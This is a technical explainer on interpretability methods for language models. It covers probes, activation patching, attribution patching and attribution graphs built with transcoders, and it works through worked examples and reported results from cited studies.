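The main probe reads Qwen's residual stream at layer 18 of 28, at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. Mishra and colleagues tested it on each of 135 families after training it on the other 134. They report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen sensitive family higher than a randomly chosen stable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

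| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict whether the model answers correctly | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction | 0.727 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| The model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model acting as judge | 0.480 |

A version of the probe that reads only one prompt, as judging a single answer requires, scored 0.747. Both versions scored well above chance. The main probe scored 0.033 higher than simple uncertainty, but with 135 families that difference is too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of stable families, the main probe missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones and the uncertainty measure missed 64.3%.

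When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, the probe scored 0.750, but training on shuffled labels gave an average of 0.734. Shuffling would normally lower the score to about 0.5, so the 0.750 is no evidence that the probe works in new areas. Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of irrelevant detail. One trained on irrelevant variables scored 0.451 on distractors with the same units as the answer, and the reverse test gave 0.511. The probe's confident mistakes suggest that it detects types of problem that tend to cause trouble, but mostly doesn't detect whether the distracting number is close to the answer.

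The causal tests gave a clearer result, at least in Qwen. Mishra and colleagues ablated four attention heads at layer 16 on 20 strongly sensitive families and measured what fraction of the drop disappeared. The average was 1.870, nearly all of it from a single head. Random changes of the same size gave 0.021, and accuracy on 40 other families barely changed. This is good evidence that the head matters to the effect. But exactly reversing the drop would give 1, and 1.870 turns a drop of 2 nats into a rise of 1.74. Because the ablation overcorrects, it doesn't show that the model went back to the intended reasoning.

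The effect carried over to problems with irrelevant variables but mostly not to problems that restated a quantity in other units. In Llama, the same procedure gave an uninformative interval from −3.5 to 6.7, and in a larger reasoning model it recovered only 0.086. Adding the direction that the probe reads to 30 stable families made only 37% of them sensitive, even at twice the probe's own scale, so the direction was not enough to produce the behaviour.

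Probes look more useful for finding which steps of a written solution matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They call a step important if the model can no longer reach the right answer without it. Probes with one hidden layer separated important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, using only activations computed before the model wrote the following steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, was right at most 60% of the time.

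The comparison is a little uneven, because the probes had training examples and Gemini had none. The labels also came from gradients inside the same models, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to guard against circularity. Still, when a probe received a step without the reasoning before it, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points, so the signal depends on more than how the step is worded. The probes identify steps that the answer depends on, but not what the model does with them.

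### From a reading to a verdict

The strength of a probe result as evidence depends on how often the probe would give the same result if the model had used the other route. Suppose a probe for Texas detects it on 95% of prompts where the model took two steps and on 60% of those where it only used a stored completion. If both routes seemed equally likely beforehand, detecting Texas raises the probability of the two-step route to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. Failing to detect it lowers the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%.

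With these numbers, the negative result is far more informative, though it isn't proof on its own. But nobody knows the two rates for a commercial model. Researchers could estimate them in models with planted shortcuts, like those that Yang and colleagues trained, but the rates may be different in commercial models. The calculation also assumes that only one route was active. If both were, the probe could read Texas, but the stored completion might still have decided the answer.

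A probe can therefore support a fairly specific claim about the Dallas prompt. For example, a probe that identified 95% of held-out cities correctly might show that Texas was readable at a certain layer and position, before "Austin" was. That result would make the two-step route more plausible. To find out whether the answer depended on Texas, the investigator has to change that activation and see whether "Austin" changes too.

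## Patching activations on a single input

For the Dallas prompt, activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, so that the right answer is "Sacramento".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
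4. Compare the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" in the three runs.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The usual score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patched run matches the clean run, and 0 means the patch had no effect. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores outside this range are possible. The formula also works for outputs other than logits, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses it for a model that predicts numbers from tables.

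A high recovery score is sometimes uninformative. Patching the residual stream at the final position after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. The score would be the same whichever earlier computation produced "Austin".

### What the corrupted prompt makes visible

Patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of patching into the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions by swapping either the letter of the right option or its content.

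The standard example is indirect object identification. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) found that GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The paper traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

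Small changes to the sentence test different parts of this circuit:

| Names in the sentence | Right answer | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Mary, named second | None |
| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | The answer and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | The answer only |
| Mary and John … John | Mary, named first | The position only |
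| John and Mary … Alice | None | No name is repeated |

The heads that steer attention mostly signal whether the repeated name came first or second. In the third row the repeated name comes first, as it does in the original, so this signal is the same in both runs and patching the heads would have little effect. An investigator could wrongly conclude that those heads play no part.

The same problem arises with Dallas. If the corrupted prompt mentions Houston, the intermediate value is Texas in both runs, so patching can't reveal the two-step route. If it mentions Oakland, both the state and the city that would trigger a stored completion change, so restoring the activations at the city's position could bring back "Austin" through either route.

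Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) chose corrupted inputs more selectively in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts and asked them four-step questions, such as who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of some person. For each question they used four corrupted inputs, each changing the entity at one step and keeping the others the same. They then patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time.

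Changing the first entity had its strongest effect in the first layer and little effect later. Changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and the remaining entities mattered in successively later layers. This pattern would make sense if the model looks up one entity after another. Once it has found the second entity, which is the same in both runs, a different first entity no longer matters. Changing all four entities in a single corrupted input would have made these stages hard to tell apart.

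### Restoring, disrupting and choosing a replacement

The procedure above restores clean activations in a corrupted run. An investigator can also patch corrupted activations into a clean run to disrupt it. Restoring tests whether an activation is enough to bring the answer back, and disrupting tests whether the answer depends on it. The same logit difference therefore means different things in the two cases. If a disrupting patch leaves a logit difference of 2.5, it has removed only a quarter of the gap.

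Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate the difference between disrupting and restoring activations. If a component needs both A and B, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. If either one is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting only one does nothing, so restoring can reveal redundant routes that disrupting misses.

Restoring activations can miss components that the output depends on. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt contains random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its saved value already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, whereas disrupting would find both the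 head and the neuron.

Disrupting an activation has an advantage for explaining a single answer because it leaves the rest of the original run in place, whereas restoring an activation shows what it can do in a different run.

The investigator also has to decide what to put in place of the original activation:

- **Zero.** This is simple, but later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results.
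- **The average over a set of inputs.** This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the fact that a name was repeated.
- **The value from another prompt.** This is the usual choice in patching. The component takes a value that it really has on some input, and the investigator controls what changes.
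- **The value from a noisy copy of the prompt.** This needs no second prompt, but the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly too little, the model still recovers the right answer.

These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons, so a claim that a component "doesn't matter" should say what replaced it.

### Choosing what to measure

A given change in logit difference changes the probabilities most near the point where the model switches answers. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the first answer's probability from 27% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 6, also an increase of 2, raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

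The choice of metric can change where a mechanism appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. When the corrupted prompt named a different subject, the last token of the subject stood out by a factor of 4.33 with probability as the metric, but only 1.22 with logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because components add to it directly, but it can mislead. Suppose that in the corrupted run "Austin" has a logit of 10 and "Sacramento" has 12. A patch that damages the model might lower both to 5. The difference would rise from −2 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.33 in the earlier example, even though "Austin" has become less likely in absolute terms. Checking each logit separately would show that both had fallen.

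### Paths and self-repair

An investigator can patch a whole layer at one position, a single attention head, or a single connection. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces and narrowing down. Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show how its influence reached the output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces a component's signal only along chosen connections. It can show whether a head affects the answer directly or by changing where a later head attends.

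It also helps with the backup heads described earlier. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do little began copying the right name, an effect researchers call self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that adds 3 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.9 when ablated.

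Path patching avoids much of this by changing only the head's direct path to the output and keeping the other heads as they were, so that they can't compensate. Patching only the direct path doesn't measure any influence the head has through other heads, which an investigator has to trace separately.

### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching takes one run per component. This is manageable for one prompt and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, but less so for its tens of thousands of connections, and much less so for features in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

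estimated effect = g · δ

Here δ is the difference between the activation's values in the two runs, and g is the gradient, which describes how the logit difference responds to a very small change in the activation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the original and patched values. Suppose a later component outputs max(0, a − 1), and the patch raises a from 0 to 3. Its output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

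*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. A GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so a shortlist of the top 20 estimates would have omitted it.

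Zhang and Wang add a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the added term is large relative to the original estimate, that is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. In one model, flagging estimates where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The correction can overshoot. For Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting it into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

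The results are least reassuring for factual recall. On the five factual combinations, the errors were 42% to 69% before correction and still 32% to 64% with the five-step version. An investigator who wants to know whether a model recalled a fact should therefore check the important components with exact patching.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods by the circuits they find. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. The paper describes plain attribution patching as a poor approximation to exact effects. Integrated gradients, a version that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs, did best overall.

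On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, exact patching had the best score, 0.02, while both kinds of estimate scored 0.03. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B it had the worst score of the three, 0.49, compared with 0.15 for plain attribution patching and 0.02 for the integrated-gradients version. Random circuits scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. It also measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to use integrated gradients to find a task's circuit, but it doesn't show that they measure a single component's effect on one prompt more accurately than patching that component does.

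Another estimate, relevance patching, assigns credit using a different rule from the gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports good results with it on the benchmark.

### The subspace illusion

A component's activation usually carries several pieces of information, so an investigator may want to patch only the direction that stands for one of them. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

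new activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

where a and b are the activations in the two runs. A common way to find v is distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Take a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

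hidden = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is 0 on every normal input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output, but this patch used the variation in h₁ to activate the normally dormant pathway through h₂.

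Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the names, as in the fourth row of the earlier table, and tried to make the model give the wrong name by patching its signal for position. The percentages below are the share of the right name's lead that disappeared. At 100%, the two names are level on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
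|---|---|---|
| One direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the patching effect, even though that part can't affect the output. Removing the part of the residual stream direction that the name movers can't use when deciding where to attend made little difference. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, which fits earlier evidence that this layer contributes little to the task.

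Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, h₃ is the obvious right answer, but part of its direction is disconnected in the mathematical sense, because a change in h₃ can cancel a change in h₂. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues think the supposed illusions reflect how networks spread information across units.

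Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they read the lower figure as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this may only produce a direction that returns the other prompt's answer, and that a proper test needs many training examples and unseen test cases.

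The objection to the test seems right, so a large drop after removing the disconnected part shouldn't count as proof of an illusion. But the MLP result doesn't depend only on that test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer may contain two real signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely because directions with the same effect appeared even after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. Since the method finds a position signal even in random weights, finding one in the trained layer doesn't show that training put it there.

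The two sides' practical advice is compatible. An investigator should find the direction using many prompts, test it on others, and prefer the residual stream to the inside of an MLP layer. It also helps to patch the whole component for comparison and to check that the patched activation stays within its normal range.

### Predicting the new answer

A patch that makes "Austin" less likely is weak evidence for the two-step route, since almost any damage to the model could do that. A better test is to swap the intermediate value and check whether the model gives the specific answer that should follow. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does this with rhyming couplets, counting a patch as successful if the model's line switches to the rhyme of the other prompt.

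A patching test is better still if the predicted answer is wrong for both prompts. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a model that adds 17 and 25 by carrying has to carry a 1, whereas 30 + 47 involves no carry. If the investigator replaces only the carry in the first sum with its value from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The patch can't produce 32 by copying the other prompt's answer, 77. In Llama-3.1 8B, patching along directions found by distributed alignment search produced the predicted result in 65% of such tests at the best layer, so the hypothesis was only partly successful.

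In the Dallas prompt, the investigator could replace the activation for Texas with the one for California from "the official bird of the state containing Oakland is". An output of "Sacramento" would again be evidence for the two-step route. "Austin" would be evidence for a stored completion, although it could also mean that the patch missed the representation of Texas that affected the answer. The name of a bird would suggest that the patch carried over the other prompt's answer instead of the state.

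As with a probe, the investigator has to choose the layer, position and direction beforehand, using other prompts. Otherwise even an output of "Sacramento" would be weak evidence, because Makelov and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome using a direction fitted to that one pair of facts.

The result may also be mixed. If "Austin" led "Sacramento" by 4 before the patch and leads by 1 afterwards, the state influenced the scores, but the answer hasn't changed. The remaining lead could come from a stored completion or from a second copy of "Texas" at another position. Patching both positions together would help distinguish these explanations.

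## Building and reading an attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph maps how tokens and features influenced one another and the answer. Probes and patches test a hypothesis the investigator already has, but an investigator can build an attribution graph without one, so the graph can reveal paths of influence that nobody had proposed.

Most current work follows the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025:

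1. Train transcoders, which imitate the model's MLP layers using features.
2. For the chosen prompt, build a local replacement model by adding error terms and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation.
3. Compute the strength of each connection between features.
4. Prune the parts with little influence on the answer.
5. Label the features that remain.
6. Group the features that play similar roles.

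The first step is needed only once per model, and the others are repeated for each prompt.

### Transcoders

A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but only a few of its many features are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

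a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains that layer's feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP's true output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term of the second equation, so its features affect only their own layer's output.

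Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

The first sum runs over layers and penalises poor imitation. The second runs over features and penalises activity. Here a is a feature's activation, d combines its output weights, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is nearly constant for strongly active features.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average and an error of 21.7%. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 processor.

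Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it can also remove real steps. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. A short path in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation had few steps.

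### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with its reconstruction gives a full replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs on tokens that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top choice matched the original's about half the time. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so errors build up across layers. Because the replacement model often gives a different answer, it is a poor basis for explaining a particular output of the original.

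The local replacement model corrects reconstruction errors for a single prompt. The investigator records the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, then adds that difference back as a constant. The investigator also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt.

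This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder that always output zero would match too, because the error terms would supply the whole output. Even an accurate transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the original model, so researchers test graphs by perturbing the original model.

Freezing makes the contributions of features additive. Suppose an attention head gives the position of "Dallas" a weight of 0.6. With that weight frozen, doubling a feature at "Dallas" doubles its contribution through the head. Without freezing, doubling the feature might also raise the weight to 0.8, which would multiply its contribution by about 2.7. Normalisation causes a similar problem because it divides by the size of the whole vector, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, treating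 the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants removes both sources of nonlinearity.

The only nonlinear step left is the threshold on each feature. The strength of the connection, or edge, from a source s to a target t is then

edge(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the amount that each unit of it adds to the target's input. This weight covers every path that runs through the residual stream and frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the target's input. If two other sources add 3 and −1, the total input is 4.

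*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that one backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges exactly. Attribution patching, by contrast, gives estimates. The edges are exact only for the frozen model, so they may not predict what would happen in the original model if changing a feature also changed attention.

The finished graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an investigator can't trace them back.

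### Measuring influence along every path

An edge covers only one step. To measure influence over longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is

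B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Consider a made-up graph with one token T ("Dallas"), one feature F ("Texas"), one error node E and the output "Austin":

| Target | Share from T | Share from F | Share from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The direct path from T to the output has a strength of 0.2. The path through F has a strength of 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. These are the only two paths, so the total influence of T on the output is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

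In this graph, both routes seem to have contributed to "Austin". The two-step route through Texas accounts for 0.5, and a direct connection, which could be a stored completion, accounts for 0.2. The remaining 0.3 comes from the error node and could belong to either route, so the split between the Texas route and the direct route could be anywhere from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. An analyst can be sure which route has the larger share only when its lead is greater than the error share, and here both are 0.3.

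These shares also don't show whether an influence is positive or negative. Edges of 5, −2 and 3 give the same shares as edges of 5, 2 and 3, but in the first case the direct route lowers the score for "Austin". The analyst therefore has to check the signs of the original edges before concluding that a route supported the answer.

A path can also raise an answer's score without explaining why the model preferred it. Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball". One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features that raise basketball and lower football. The second path does more to explain why the model answered "basketball" rather than "football". For questions about why a model chose one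 answer over another, it is usually better to trace the difference between the two answers' scores (logits), which the software released by Hanna and colleagues can do.

### How much the graph captures

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features researchers can inspect. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. In the made-up graph, it is 0.7. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

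Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the calculation in full, with the output itself given a weight of 1. In the made-up graph, 0.7 of the output's input and all of F's input come from tokens or features, and F has a weight of 0.5:

completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.8

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

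| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ much more because a path counts only if it contains no error nodes, and per-layer graphs have longer paths. If features and tokens supplied 90% of the input at every step, they would account for 81% of the influence after two steps but only 48% after seven. Even in the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, which is enough to make many comparisons between two routes inconclusive.

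Zhuo and colleagues report newer figures for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. Their method fixes the total number of active features per token and learns during training how to divide them between layers. It averaged a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts. These averages come from a different model and different prompts, so they don't show how much graphs have improved since 2025.

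Their comparison also shows that a higher replacement score doesn't necessarily mean a better transcoder. JumpReLU transcoders had the worst reconstruction of the four designs, leaving 32.2% of the variance unexplained against 27.1% for the new method, but they had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this score to a larger number of active features, 452 per token instead of 360, which gave the graph more paths that avoided error nodes. More features also make a graph harder to read.

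*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how well a transcoder imitates the MLP outputs, from replacement, how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original model's behaviour. It counts the replacement score, despite that score's name, as a measure of reconstruction. Reconstruction and replacement can move in opposite directions. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe further training that brought a replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

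None of these numbers measures whether a person learns anything from the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Error nodes cause some of the failures. When Ameisen and colleagues investigated why a model refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

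A graph can also leave out a feature whose inactivity affected the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that become inactive when it recognises a name. To explain why it answered a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst needs to know what suppressed these features, but a standard graph shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name.

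### Pruning, labelling and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, the pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps those that account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. They show how the node threshold affects one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym:

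| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning lowers completeness because the calculation treats removed nodes as errors. A route that depends on one strong feature will probably survive pruning, but one with the same total influence spread over 50 weak features may disappear. An analyst should therefore check a less heavily pruned graph before reporting that an answer had only one route.

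The analyst next decides what each feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is most active, the tokens it makes more likely and the features it connects to. Features near the beginning and end of the model are usually the easiest to interpret, since many respond to or promote a particular word. Those in the middle are more abstract.

Labelling mistakes can change the conclusion about a route. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the example texts, but it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The wrong label describes a result rather than the inputs, so using it would misplace a step of the calculation. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit sum, and most subjects don't allow such a complete check.

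The analyst also decides which features to treat as one unit, called a supernode. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped these features because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. The simplified graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from there to the answer, "DAG".

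The right grouping is less obvious for the Dallas prompt. Suppose one feature responds to Texan cities. If an analyst puts it in a "Texas" group, its influence counts toward the two-step route, but if they put it in a "Dallas" group, the same influence looks direct. Both choices are defensible, so the analyst should report whether the conclusion depends on the grouping.

Groups are also hard to reuse across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the work of grouping features by hand.

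### Explaining where the model attended

Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it can show that a head carried information from one position to another but not why the head attended there. Sometimes the reason for the attention is the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which suggests that the model copied the name but doesn't explain why it attended to that name.

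Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the query, where the head brings information, and the key, where the information comes from. If features describe both vectors, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a(i) · a(j) · m(i, j) + terms for bias and error

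Here a(i) is the activation of a feature at the query position, a(j) is the activation of a feature at the key position, and m(i, j) measures how strongly the head responds to the pair. If the activations are 2 and 3 and m is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to identify which scores to examine.

In the Sally example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the score calculation in about 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to remove the features from fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

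The method also helped explain the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model copied "B" from option B. The new analysis found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured that step.

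Another result bears on whether a model works out an answer or uses a shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" if the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads responded when the colour and the object matched, and others when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model retrieves "yellow" and compares it with the colour in the question.

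The same heads seemed to help the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23. They responded to a match between the 5 and features for numbers spaced five apart. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model had first calculated 23, so a correct "Yes" to a sum is poor evidence that the model added the numbers.

This approach has its own drawbacks. The number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues placed features in the residual stream at every layer to break up the paths. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation from itself, instead of transcoders. As a result, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for very similar inputs. The method also explains attention scores one position at a time, although the final attention weight also depends on the scores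 at other positions.

Another solution is to replace the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention that separates behaviours mixed together in the original heads. The paper's 2025 version combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered the kind of copying circuit in the Sally example, but the model was too limited to show much else.

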